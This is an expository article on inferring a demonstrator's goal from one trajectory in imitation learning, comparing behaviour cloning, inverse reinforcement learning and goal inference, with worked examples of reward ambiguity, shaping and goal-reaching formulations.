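# Inferring a demonstrator's goal from a single trajectory: when one goal state can stand in for a full reward function

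## The problem of learning a task from one demonstration

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a simulated character, learns a task by watching someone else do it. The agent usually sees many demonstrations. In a harder version, called zero-shot imitation, it sees only one and must then perform the task without further training or practice. One way to make this manageable is goal inference, in which the agent ignores most of what the demonstrator did and infers only the state the demonstrator was trying to reach.

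Suppose a household robot watches a person once as she carries a cup of tea from the kitchen counter to a table. Tomorrow the robot has to bring the tea, starting from the other side of the room, where the person's exact path will be of little use. It needs to judge which parts of the demonstration were the task and which were incidental. The person ended at the table, but she also walked around the rug, went slowly, used her left hand and finished standing by the window.

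### The basic terms

The terms for this problem come from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn to act for reward. A *state* describes everything in the room that affects what can happen next, such as where the cup and the robot are, how full the cup is, and how the robot's arm is bent. An *action* is what the robot does in one time step, such as turning a joint by a few degrees. Each action leads to a new state that depends partly on chance, since the gripper can slip. A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of states and actions from one demonstration, (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …).

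A *policy*, written π(a | s), gives the action to take, or the probability of each action, in every state. The recorded trajectory contains only the states that the person passed through, but the robot's policy must also work in states the person never reached, such as those on the far side of the room.

A *reward function* r(s, a) gives a number to each state and action. For the tea it might give 1 for every step in which the cup stands on the table, −5 for a spill and −0.1 for each step on the rug. The agent seeks the largest expected sum of these numbers, usually with *discounting*: a reward t steps in the future counts for γᵗ of its value, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Zheng, Bastankhah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Maximize Rewards via Reaching Goals*, write the quantity to maximise as

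J(π) = (1 − γ) · E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here E is the average over all random outcomes. The factor 1 − γ only rescales the total, so that a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1.

A *goal state* is a state, or a setting of some of its features, that the demonstrator is trying to reach. For example, "cup upright on the table" specifies the state of the cup but not where the robot stands. The *goal space* is the set of goal states the agent can choose from. A *goal-conditioned policy*, π(a | s, g), takes the goal g as an extra input, so the same policy can bring the cup to the table or to the sink. Its reward is usually 1 in each step where the goal holds and 0 otherwise.

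If the robot gets the cup to the table at step T and leaves it there, the discounted sum in the formula above is exactly γᵀ. With γ = 0.9, arriving after 10 steps gives a sum of about 0.35, and arriving after 20 steps gives about 0.12. So an agent that pursues a goal in this form also prefers to reach it quickly, whether or not the person cared about speed.

### Three responses to the demonstration

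The robot can copy the actions. In *behaviour cloning*, the standard method, a learning algorithm adjusts the policy until it gives high probability to the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. This is ordinary supervised learning and needs no reward. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes such policies as fragile because one wrong action can lead to a state that the demonstrations never covered, where the policy has no examples to follow and drifts away from the expert's behaviour. The tea robot is in such a state from its first step. Copying also assumes that both bodies work alike. Burnwal and colleagues give the example of a slow robot that cannot learn this way from a fast one, and a person's arm differs from a robot's in much more than speed.

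The agent can instead try to recover the reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward function under which the observed behaviour is optimal or close to it, and the agent then plans with that reward. A robot that had learned that tea on the table is good and that spills and the rug are bad could plan from any starting point. But many rewards fit the same behaviour. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the simplest example, a reward of zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, notes that infinitely many reward functions could explain an expert's behaviour. In the kitchen, a dislike of the rug, a liking for the view from the window or a habit could each explain the detour, and one trajectory gives little evidence for choosing between them.

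The remaining response is to infer the goal. The robot considers only rewards of the form "1 when g holds, 0 otherwise", so the single unknown is g. This rules out the all-zero reward and all the mixtures of rug, window and habit. Some ambiguity remains, because a person halfway across the room with a cup might be heading for the table or for the shelf behind it. Once the robot has chosen a goal, it passes it to a goal-conditioned policy that it trained beforehand. Formally, this is still reward recovery, but with far fewer candidate rewards. The shortcut is sound only if those candidates include the right reward or one close enough to it.

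### The claim that one goal state is enough

Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026) base their method in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* on the observation that "many useful tasks can be summarized by a single goal state". We call this the *goal-as-summary hypothesis*. It means that, for many useful tasks, an agent can reproduce what mattered in a demonstration from one goal state alone.

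The agent receives one trajectory and must produce a policy with no additional data, no interaction with the environment and no updates to its parameters. "What mattered" to the demonstrator is defined by her reward function, which the agent never sees. The imitation succeeds if the agent's policy earns nearly as much of that reward as the demonstrator's own policy would, and the shortfall is called the *regret*. The hypothesis is that, for many useful tasks, the goal space contains some g such that a policy for reaching g has low regret. Such a g exists if the person only wanted tea on the table, but "cup on the table" may not be enough if she also cared a good deal about the rug.

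Put this way, the hypothesis concerns only whether a good summary exists, not whether an agent can identify it from a single trajectory. A method can therefore fail to identify the summary even on a task that fits the hypothesis perfectly.

The abstract of *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* makes the claim for "many useful tasks", while the lay summary on the conference page makes a stronger claim, for "most tasks". The difference affects what a robot may assume, even if it looks like loose wording. The weaker claim means that the method is worth having for a large class of tasks, and Wantlin and colleagues name navigation and manipulation. If most tasks fit the method, a robot would also have reason to treat any new demonstration as goal-reaching unless there is evidence against it.

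If sixty of a household's hundred chores can be reduced to a goal state, it is true that "most" can, but a robot that always assumes a goal will use the wrong kind of summary for the other forty. If only twenty can, it is arguably still true that "many" can, but the same assumption is wrong for eighty. So if the claim is only that "many" tasks reduce to a goal state, somebody has to check each task before relying on the method. The check is still prudent if the claim is "most", though skipping it is easier to excuse.

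The evidence supports the claim that a single goal state can stand in for the reward function in many tasks, but not the claim that it can in most. Establishing "most" would require a population of tasks and a way of counting them, and the simulated control tasks in Wantlin and colleagues' experiments are not a sample of everyday tasks. They acknowledge in their limitations section that "not all reward functions are goal reaching", and counter-examples are easy to find. A dancer often finishes where she started, so a robot that took her final position as the goal could achieve it without moving.

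*Zero-Shot Visual Imitation* (Pathak, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2018) based its training method on the intuition that, for most tasks, reaching the goal matters more than how one reaches it. This claim is only comparative, so it can be true of delivering a cup of tea even if spilling half of it on the way would be a serious failure. The robot received each demonstration as a series of images and treated each image in turn as its next goal, which preserved a good part of the route. Adding the new training method raised its accuracy in tying a knot in a rope from 36% to 60%. This and the paper's other results therefore support imitation through a series of goals more than they support the idea that the final goal would have been enough.

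### Where the idea comes from

The question of what someone is trying to do is much older than robot learning. *The plan recognition problem* (Schmidt, Sridharan and Goodson, 1978) presented BELIEVER, a psychological theory of how people understand another person's actions, in which the observer infers the actor's goal and organises the actions into a plan. The theory covered actions that fail to achieve their goal and actions that follow norms, so the observer had to infer more than a goal. Kautz (1991) described plan recognition as the inverse of plan synthesis, and noted that nearly all the work on it had dealt with particular kinds of recognition in particular domains.

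Psychologists later gave the inverse a probabilistic form. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) modelled an observer who assumes that people plan roughly rationally and infers their goals with Bayes' rule. The probability of a goal given the actions is proportional to the probability of the actions given the goal, times the goal's prior probability. They compared the model with the judgements of people who watched animated figures move through mazes. Their simplest notion of a goal was to bring about one particular state of the environment, as in the hypothesis above. They called this notion "too inflexible" for the goals that people attribute to each other, and extended it with goals that change along the way and goals that contain subgoals. Their criticism concerns how people understand each other, so the simple notion may still be good enough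 for a machine that only has to repeat the task.

Inverse reinforcement learning grew out of control theory, where Kalman asked in 1964 which objective a given control law optimises. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, brought the problem to reinforcement learning and described all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. They considered the size of this set the key issue, and proposed choosing the reward function that best separates the observed policy from worse ones. One of the reward functions they worked with, reproduced in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, rewards a single state, so it was in effect a goal.

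*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) handled the ambiguity differently, by assuming that the demonstrator favours high-reward behaviour but acts with some randomness. Under this assumption, paths with equal reward are equally probable, and a path's probability increases exponentially with its reward. The paper's main application already combined a reward with a goal. Ziebart and colleagues learned one set of road costs for all drivers from the GPS traces of 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, and let only the destination differ from trip to trip. They could then use these costs to compute, from a partly driven route, which of five destinations the driver was probably heading for.

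These are favourable conditions for goal inference. The model had already learned drivers' preferences about motorways and hard left turns from thousands of miles of driving before it inferred any destinations, whereas the tea robot has to learn everything from one trajectory.

A separate line of work concerned agents that can reach many goals. *Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993) introduced an algorithm for goals that change over time. It applied what it had learned about one goal to others, and it outperformed ordinary Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, in a moderately large artificial environment. The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes later work. A 2011 system kept a separate estimate of future reward for each goal. In 2015, researchers replaced these separate estimates with a single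 neural network that takes the goal as an input and generalises to new goals. Hindsight learning, which became prominent in 2017, lets an agent reinterpret an old trajectory using a new goal. If a robot tries to put a cup on a table but puts it on a chair instead, the trajectory can serve as an example of putting a cup on a chair.

In zero-shot imitation, the agent already has a policy for reaching any goal, so a demonstration only has to identify the goal. Pathak and colleagues trained such a policy on their robots' own exploration, without showing them an expert's actions. Wantlin and colleagues added a learned model that infers one goal from a whole trajectory. They call the method contrastive inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, but an older framework has the same initials, so "contrastive IRL" is the clearer short name.

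### What a goal leaves out, and why it matters for alignment

Goal inference also bears on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL, 2016) defines this problem as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive reward according to the human's reward function, which the robot does not know at the start. In such a game, an inferred goal state is the robot's guess at the human's reward, and it gives no weight to anything that happens on the way to that state.

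In the rug example, the person walked around the rug because tea stains. Tomorrow the robot starts from the far side of the room, where the direct route to the table takes 10 steps across the rug and the detour takes 14. If the robot has inferred the goal "cup on the table", the direct route is worth 0.35 to it and the detour about 0.23, so it has a reason to cross the rug. The robot inferred the goal correctly, but it takes a route that the person took some trouble to avoid.

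Better planning does not help here, because a better planner finds the short cut more reliably. The trajectory includes the detour, but a model that explains behaviour only by goals and randomness must either treat the detour as random or infer the wrong goal to explain it.

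## Choosing between copying actions, recovering a reward and inferring a goal

A single trajectory holds far too little evidence to determine a full reward function, so an agent that recovers one has to assume most of its values. With enough evidence, recovering the reward would be the safer choice because, unlike a goal state, a reward function can account for the rug. Copying the actions and inferring a goal also rest on assumptions, and the choice of approach depends mainly on which assumptions suit the task.

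### What each approach needs and what carries over

Behaviour cloning estimates the demonstrator's policy from her recorded actions. It needs no practice and no model of the room, so it takes little effort when there are enough demonstrations to cover the situations the robot will meet. But according to Burnwal and colleagues, the expert and the imitator must have identical action spaces, and every action must lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. Even two robots of the same make can fail the second condition, because a faulty joint, a low battery, a heavier load or a more slippery floor changes what an action does.

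Reward recovery estimates the reward function r(s, a). The learner then needs either a model of the room or practice in it to find a good policy for that reward. The same reward can be reused from a new starting point, and in principle with a new body, provided it depends on the cup and the room and not on the demonstrator's joints.

Goal inference estimates only g, and most of the effort goes into training before the demonstration. The robot can often infer the goal from the recorded states alone, so the demonstrator may have a different body. The goal carries over to a new starting state, and to a new room if its description still applies there. For example, "cup on the table" still describes the intended result if the table has moved, whereas "cup at position (3, 7)" does not. If the robot's body changes, the goal is still right, but the robot may have to relearn how to reach it.

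### Why one trajectory cannot fix a reward

A trajectory does not determine a reward, because many policies fit the same demonstration and many rewards fit each of those policies. Many rewards would still fit even if the robot learned the person's whole policy and the person never made a mistake.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which behaviour is best. If tea on the table is worth 100 instead of 1, and the penalties for spills and the rug grow in proportion, the best route stays the same. A demonstrator who acts with some randomness, however, makes fewer random moves when the rewards are larger. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of how people choose routes and activities, points out that rescaling can still go unnoticed if the assumed randomness changes with it. An observer who knows neither the scale of the rewards nor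 the degree of randomness cannot separate their effects.

Adding a constant to every reward is also harmless, but only if the episode length is fixed or otherwise controlled. Suppose the episode ends when the cup reaches a table two steps away, and arrival earns 5. With γ = 0.9, delivering the tea is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and wandering about is worth 0. If every step earns an extra 1, delivery is worth 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, but wandering forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so a robot with this reward would never deliver the tea.

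*Potential-based shaping* is a less obvious change. Pick any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and replace the reward for a step from s to s′ with

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In 1999, Ng and colleagues proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that this change preserves the optimal policy for any Φ. They also showed that, without further assumptions about the environment, only shaping and positive linear changes are guaranteed to preserve it.

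Suppose a room has three states: the counter, the middle of the room and the table. The robot can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring state. Once the cup is on the table, it stays there and the robot earns 1 per step. Φ is 10 in the middle and 0 elsewhere, and γ = 0.9.

| Step | Original reward | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the counter | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Counter to middle | 0 | 9 | 9 |
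| Stay in the middle | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Middle to counter | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Middle to table | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| Stay at the table | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Going straight to the table is worth 8.1 under the original reward and 9 − 0.9 × 10 + 8.1 = 8.1 under the shaped one. Walking to the middle of the room and staying there forever is worth 0 under both. The values match because the added terms cancel from one step to the next, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, which no later choice can affect. Someone who saw only the last column, however, would think that the person liked the middle of the room and hated going to the table.

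The difference can matter once the room changes. Suppose the robot has stored the 9 as the reward for the action "forward from the counter", which a reward function r(s, a) allows. If a chair now blocks the way, "forward" leaves the robot at the counter and still earns 9. Pushing against the chair for ever is worth 90, while standing at the table for ever is worth 10. The original reward would give nothing for pushing. A reward that fits the old room perfectly can therefore fail in the new one, even though transfer to new rooms is a main reason for recovering a reward. The robot avoids this failure if it recomputes the shaping term from the state it actually reaches.

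An all-zero reward fits any behaviour if the demonstrator is perfectly rational, but under the maximum-entropy model her route can be evidence against it. In that model, a demonstrator with nothing to gain chooses her moves uniformly at random, so with five possible moves per step, a given ten-step route has a probability of about one in ten million. A reward for reaching the table can make the same route far more likely.

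Even under this model, expert behaviour identifies the reward only up to a shaping potential, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the reward can take any value where the demonstrator never goes. More data of the same kind do not help, since complete rewards are in general unrecoverable "even with infinite data", according to *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026). The reason, according to *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026), is that demonstrations reveal which actions a person prefers in a given state but not how good it is to be in that state.

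### Counting the unknowns

Suppose a room is divided into 100 squares, with five possible moves in each, including staying put. A reward function has 500 unknown numbers, one for each square and move. A goal is one of the 100 squares, which takes less than seven bits to specify.

Now suppose the robot knows the person's full policy, with the exact probability of every move. The five probabilities in each square add up to 1, so four of them are independent, which gives 400 known numbers. That leaves 100 free numbers, one per square, and these are the values of the potential. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the whole family of fitting rewards in closed form. For a policy that does not change over time, it reduces to

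r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + ν(s) − γ E[ν(s′)]

where ν is any function of the state. A 14-step trajectory provides much less than a full policy. It shows the person's choice in at most 14 squares and no choice at all in the other 86.

Researchers often reduce the 500 numbers by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, as Ziebart and colleagues did with roads. The learner compares how often the demonstrator met each feature with how often its model predicts she would, and adjusts the weights to close the gap. With one trajectory, some weights can fall without limit. The demonstrator never stepped on the rug, but a model with any randomness predicts a few steps there, so each update lowers the rug's weight further. The same happens to the doormat, the corner behind the sofa and every other feature she didn't happen to touch. A prior or a penalty on large weights prevents this,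 but adds another assumption.

Restricting the answer to goals removes more of the ambiguity. A goal reward is always 1 or 0, so its scale is fixed and it has no added constant, and the restriction also excludes its shaped versions. This reduction in ambiguity comes from the assumption, because the trajectory is equally probable under a goal reward and its shaped versions, so no observation of the person in that room could favour one over the other.

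This hardly matters for shaping, because both rewards produce the same behaviour in the same room. The squares the person never entered are a more serious problem. A goal reward assigns 0 to the rug, but nothing in the demonstration supports 0 over −0.1 or −5, and the detour is, if anything, weak evidence against 0. A robot may also assign a 99% probability to the table being the goal, but that probability only compares the table with other goals (a later section gives the formula), so it is not evidence that the task was to reach a goal.

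More varied evidence would help, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) explains in general terms why behaviour from several tasks leaves less ambiguity than behaviour from one. In the kitchen, the robot could watch the person start from another corner, or carry the tea when the rug is rolled up. If she then walks straight across the floor, the rug was probably the reason for her detour. Zero-shot imitation allows only one trajectory, so the robot can't make this kind of check.

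### Separating what people want from how they err

All of this assumes that the person acts more or less in line with her own reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward into behaviour and contains all her biases and mistakes. An observer who knows her full policy π looks for a pair with p(R) = π. Every reward function belongs to at least one such pair, because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward.

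This result also applies to goals. The person with the cup may want it on the table and be competent. She may want it in the sink and mistake the table for the sink, or want it anywhere except the table and do the opposite of what would help. With 100 candidate goals there are still at least 100 explanations, each with its own planner. Goal inference can pick one only because its designer has fixed the planner in advance.

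Choosing the simplest explanation is not enough to identify what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and show that some absurd pairs are about as simple as any. One combines a zero reward with a planner that ignores rewards. Another gives the person a reward of 1 for doing whatever she does. They also show that reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the complexity about the same, so simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. The resulting mistakes could be serious, because an earlier theorem that they apply here shows that for any policy an agent adopts, some reward function gives it at least half of the worst possible regret.

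The weaker part of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is their conjecture that a *reasonable* account of a person is more complex than the absurd ones, because human biases take a lot of information to describe. The shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour may have to describe those biases anyway, in which case the reasonable account would add little complexity. The reversal result does not depend on the conjecture, so the observer still needs some assumption beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative". They concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and observation alone cannot supply them.

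In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any series of observations. The observer must find any reasonable approximation to what she wants. Here "goal" means everything the person wants, which is far more than a goal state. He considers even this "easy" problem wide open. A more accurate model of her behaviour only makes a better copy of her, mistakes included. To do better than she does, a system needs to know which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, so Christiano calls the model of errors "the main affair".

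He also grants that the problem is solvable in sufficiently narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another as opposed to designing a city, where people act roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. Carrying tea is much closer to driving. The robot only has to assume that the person tends to choose easier ways of getting what she wants, and it does not have to improve on her aims. Errors in this assumption also matter less when the list of goals is short. If the table and the sink lie in opposite directions, the robot can still rank the table first with a noise model that is quite wrong, whereas an error in the same model can shift every number in a recovered reward.

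This reply is convincing for many household tasks, but it fails if the mistakes are systematic. Armstrong and Mindermann note that repeated suboptimal actions mislead an observer who treats them as noise. If someone goes every morning to the shelf where the sugar used to be, a robot that treats her mistakes as noise has good reason to conclude that she wants to be at the shelf.

### Learning from examples with known answers

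Researchers can collect behaviour on tasks where they already know the reward and train a model to predict the reward from the behaviour, instead of assuming how people err. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) did this in *Supervised Reward Inference* with a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point or pick up an object and place it. Their standard dataset had 1,280 tasks, each with up to 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their true reward. One neural network condensed a task's demonstrations into a short code, and a second used this code to predict the reward of any state. They then used reinforcement learning to train a policy on the predicted reward.

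They also trained one variant to predict the goal's coordinates and another to predict the correct actions, and ran the same tests on all three ways of responding to a demonstration. Many of the demonstrations were deliberately bad. In the "gesture" condition, the arm moved towards the object's goal position without touching the object. In the "hard" condition, it circled a point on the opposite side of the workspace from the goal. The score is 1 minus the fraction of the starting distance to the goal that remains, averaged over time.

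| Test | Reward | Goal | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place, gesture, 1,280 tasks | 0.822 | 0.790 | 0.791 |
| Reach, hard, 1,280 tasks | 0.930 | 0.972 | 0.958 |
| Reach, hard, 80 tasks | 0.812 | 0.927 | 0.807 |
| Pick and place, hard, 80 tasks | 0.502 | 0.764 | 0.744 |

Policies trained on the true reward scored 0.903 on pick-and-place and 0.957 on reaching, while the ordinary imitation methods scored zero or less in these conditions. Reward inference's lead in the gesture test is smaller than its standard error of 0.051. Goal inference has a much clearer advantage when there are only 80 training tasks. Schwarzer and colleagues attribute this advantage to reinforcement learning, which can exploit a small error in a learned reward and produce very different behaviour, whereas a small error in a goal only leaves the arm slightly off target.

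Part of that advantage probably comes from the experimental set-up. The goal variant used an expert controller with access to the simulator to act on its prediction, while the reward variant had to learn a policy from scratch. Every task was also designed to have a goal position. The comparison is therefore good evidence that goals are easier to learn when they fit the task, but it provides little evidence about how often they fit.

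One reaching test used a demonstrator much like the one who does the opposite of what would help. The arm went straight to the mirror image of the goal, but all three variants recovered nearly perfect behaviour from one demonstration per task. They could do so because the training labels had shown that these demonstrators always behave this way. The labels thus supply the information that Armstrong and Mindermann found missing, but only for demonstrators who behave like those in the training data.

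Despite the scores, Schwarzer and colleagues do not recommend goals in every case. If the environment's dynamics change, a robot can train a new policy on the learned reward, whereas predicted actions stay wrong until someone collects new data. Rewards may also be easier to label, because a person can often judge whether a state is good without knowing which joint movements would be best or how to describe all the tasks with a common set of goal coordinates.

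A method can also use goal states to build a reward function. In *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the reward function as a short Python program that should give high values to successful states and low values to all others. The method keeps the best programs, shows the language model the states they score incorrectly, asks for a revision and repeats. In an optional first step, the language model picks out the demonstrated states that solve the task, and the method adds the rest of the demonstration to the negative examples.

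In BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks such as opening doors and fetching objects, Sapora and colleagues counted only the last state of each expert trajectory as a success. This treats the final state as the goal, but the learned reward is a program that tests for success more generally, so it can apply in a grid with a different layout. Eight expert trajectories per task were enough to produce programs that perfectly separated successes from other states on held-out data, and even one gave useful results. Agents trained on these rewards opened two doors in the right order in every trial, compared with 37% of trials for GAIL, an older imitation method that had 2,000 trajectories per task.

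Perfect separation did not guarantee a good policy. On a task that required opening a matching door, agents trained on the written reward succeeded in 35% of trials, compared with 79% for agents trained on the true reward. On other long tasks, Sapora and colleagues found that an agent can get stuck if a correct reward gives no credit for progress, and that asking the language model to add such credit helped. Shaping therefore helps an agent learn from a reward, even though it makes the reward impossible to identify from behaviour. A person can also read the written programs and check whether they mention the rug.

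### When each approach is the better choice

| Situation | Better choice | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Many demonstrations, same body and room, and the manner of moving matters | Copy the actions | Recorded actions that cover the states the robot will meet |
| One demonstration, a new starting point, and only the outcome matters | Infer the goal | A policy that can already reach the goals in the goal space |
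| A demonstrator with a different body, and only the outcome matters | Infer the goal | A description of the outcome that fits both bodies |
| Costs along the way matter, and demonstrations come from several starts or rooms | Recover the reward | A model of the room or a chance to practise |
| The room or the robot will change, and more than the outcome matters | Recover the reward | A reward tied to states, and retraining after each change |
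| Demonstrators only gesture, or err in a consistent way | Train a model on labelled examples; predict goals if all the tasks share one form of goal, otherwise rewards | Labelled behaviour from similar demonstrators |
| One demonstration, and costs along the way matter | None of the three is reliable | More demonstrations, or a person who states the costs |

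## Checking whether a task can be written as reaching a state

Goal inference suits tasks in which only the outcome matters, but an outcome such as "the cup is on the table" can describe several tasks. The person may want the cup to stay there, to arrive quickly, or just to touch the table at some point. A robot that infers the right goal state can still fail if it pursues a different one of these tasks from the one the person wants.

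### Three senses of reaching a goal

The usual goal reward is 1 at every step where the goal holds and 0 otherwise, so the best policy is to reach the goal and stay there. Wantlin and colleagues use this reward, scaled by 1 − γ.

An agent that should *reach the goal as fast as possible* loses one point for every step until it arrives, and then the episode ends. Researchers call this the stochastic shortest path problem. Nothing that happens to the cup after the episode ends affects the score.

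An agent that only has to pass through the goal once maximises its probability of ever reaching the goal. *J-P* (2024), a technical report on expected rewards, derives this probability from an ordinary reward. It adds a sink, a state the agent can never leave, and sends the agent there right after it visits the goal. The agent can then collect the goal reward at most once, so its expected total reward is the probability of reaching the goal.

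Suppose the robot can toss the cup onto the table from a distance. The cup lands upright after 3 steps and slides off the edge one step later. The robot could also carry the cup across the rug in 10 steps or around it in 14. With γ = 0.9, the three senses give these scores:

| Behaviour | Reach and stay (discounted sum) | As fast as possible (steps) | Pass through once (probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
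| Toss the cup | 0.07 | 3 | 1 |
| Carry it across the rug | 0.35 | 10 | 1 |
| Carry it around the rug | 0.23 | 14 | 1 |

A robot rewarded for speed tosses the cup, and one rewarded for keeping the cup at the goal carries it across the rug. A robot rewarded only for passing through the goal gets the same reward from all three options.

The senses can also conflict when the goal specifies the entire state. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2026) compares three formulations from the research literature. With a *persistent goal*, the agent receives reward for every step it spends at the goal. With *exact timing*, it receives reward only if it is at the goal at step K. With an *opportunity window*, it receives reward for its first arrival within K steps, and more if it arrives earlier. The paper proves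 that each formulation can have a different best policy in the same environment.

In their example, an agent has to cross a river. It can take a bridge, which always works but takes three steps, or jump, which usually lands it in a trap. Suppose a jump succeeds 8% of the time from the starting point and 10% of the time from one step further on, with γ = 0.5 and K = 2. For a persistent goal, the bridge is best, because arriving at the third step is worth 0.5² = 0.25 relative to arriving at the first, compared with 0.08 for jumping at once. For exact timing, the bridge is too slow, so the agent should take one step and then jump, which succeeds 10% of the time. In the opportunity window, the agent should jump immediately, because waiting for the better jump halves its value to 0.05.

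Modirshanechi and colleagues also found conditions under which these differences disappear. If the window never closes, the opportunity window and the persistent goal have the same best stationary policies (those that do not change over time). If the result of every action is certain, the shortest path is best for both, however long the window is. If the agent can wait anywhere, it can satisfy both exact timing and an undiscounted window by arriving early and waiting.

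These results assume that the goal specifies the whole state, including the cup's speed. "Cup on the table" doesn't specify speed, so even in a deterministic environment, tossing the cup can be the fastest way to get it onto the table without reliably keeping it there.

The choice of sense matters for imitation because the robot trains its goal-conditioned policy before it sees the demonstration, so a robot trained in one sense may do badly on a task that the person meant in another. Modirshanechi and colleagues point out that many training methods have one formulation built in. Contrastive reinforcement learning, on which Wantlin and colleagues build, relies on a persistent goal. The simplest form of hindsight learning treats the last state of a fixed-length trajectory as the goal, which is closer to exact timing.

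Wantlin and colleagues mention the case of tossing a ball to a certain height, where the last state of the demonstration may not reveal the goal. A robot that inferred the height correctly could still get the task wrong. If it had learned to reach goals and stay there, and its arm were long enough, its best strategy would be to hold the ball at that height instead of tossing it.

Rewarding the robot for getting closer can also cause problems. Control engineers often describe a target by a quadratic cost, such as the squared distance from it at each step. In *Why Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Works*, Lawrence and Mesbah (2025) derive a gap between the best behaviour under such costs and the best behaviour under the goal reward, and use it to explain why the denser reward can fail.

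### Turning any reward into a goal

So far the goal has been something in the room, but the strongest formal argument for goals drops this restriction. In *Learning to Maximize Rewards via Reaching Goals*, Zheng, Bastankhah and colleagues prove that any discounted reward problem can be turned into a goal-reaching problem by adding two states and changing the transition probabilities.

The construction treats discounting as a risk that the episode will stop. With γ = 0.99, the episode has a 0.01 probability of stopping after each step. When it stops, the agent moves to a *success state* or a *failure state* and stays there. The reward for its latest action determines the probability of each.

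For this to work, every reward must lie between 0 and 1, so that it can serve as a probability. Zheng and colleagues therefore subtract the smallest possible reward from each reward and divide by the range. If p(s′ | s, a) is the original probability of moving from s to s′ after action a, the new probabilities are

P(s′ | s, a) = γ p(s′ | s, a)

P(success | s, a) = (1 − γ) r(s, a)

P(failure | s, a) = (1 − γ)(1 − r(s, a))

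They add up to 1. The agent's only goal is the success state.

The proof looks at the *hitting time*, the step at which the agent first reaches success. To arrive at step h, the agent must first get through h − 1 steps without the episode stopping, which has probability γʰ⁻¹. During those steps it moves through the room exactly as it would have done in the original problem. The episode must then stop in success, which has probability (1 − γ) times the expected reward at that point. So

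P(first reach success at step h) = (1 − γ) γʰ⁻¹ E[r(sₕ₋₁, aₕ₋₁)]

Adding this up over all h gives the probability of ever reaching success:

(1 − γ) · E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

This is J(π), the agent's original objective. A policy therefore maximises the probability of success if and only if it maximises reward.

The theorem assumes that the agent cares only about whether it ever reaches success. Staying there takes no effort, but preferring to get there sooner changes the task. Zheng and colleagues show that an agent that applies a second discount γ′ to the converted problem acts as if the original discount were γγ′. If both discounts are 0.99, their product is about 0.98, so the agent looks roughly 50 steps ahead instead of 100.

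### What happened in practice

Zheng and colleagues tested the conversion on Cliff Walking, a standard exercise in which an agent crosses a grid of 48 squares without stepping off a cliff. The reward is 0 at the goal, −1 for an ordinary step and −100 for a step onto the cliff. The rescaled rewards are 1, 0.99 and 0. With an illustrative discount of 0.99, the converted problem looks like this:

| What the agent does | Original reward | Rescaled reward | Moves to success | Moves to failure | Continues |
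|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at the goal | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Takes an ordinary step | −1 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.99 |
| Steps onto the cliff | −100 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

An agent that wanders forever, without falling or reaching the goal, ends in success 99% of the time. An agent that walks to the goal in ten steps and stays there ends in success about 99.9% of the time. The second agent is better, as the theorem implies, but a learner that sees only how episodes end gets very little evidence of this. It would need roughly 500 episodes of each behaviour to tell them apart by counting successes, or about 100,000 steps in total at an average of 100 steps per episode.

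The experiment used that amount of data, with 100,000 steps from the original problem for Q-learning and another 100,000 from the converted problem for four methods designed for goals or shortest paths. These methods can learn more from each step than simple counting does. Even so, Q-learning quickly reached the goal in every trial, while the other four struggled to match it.

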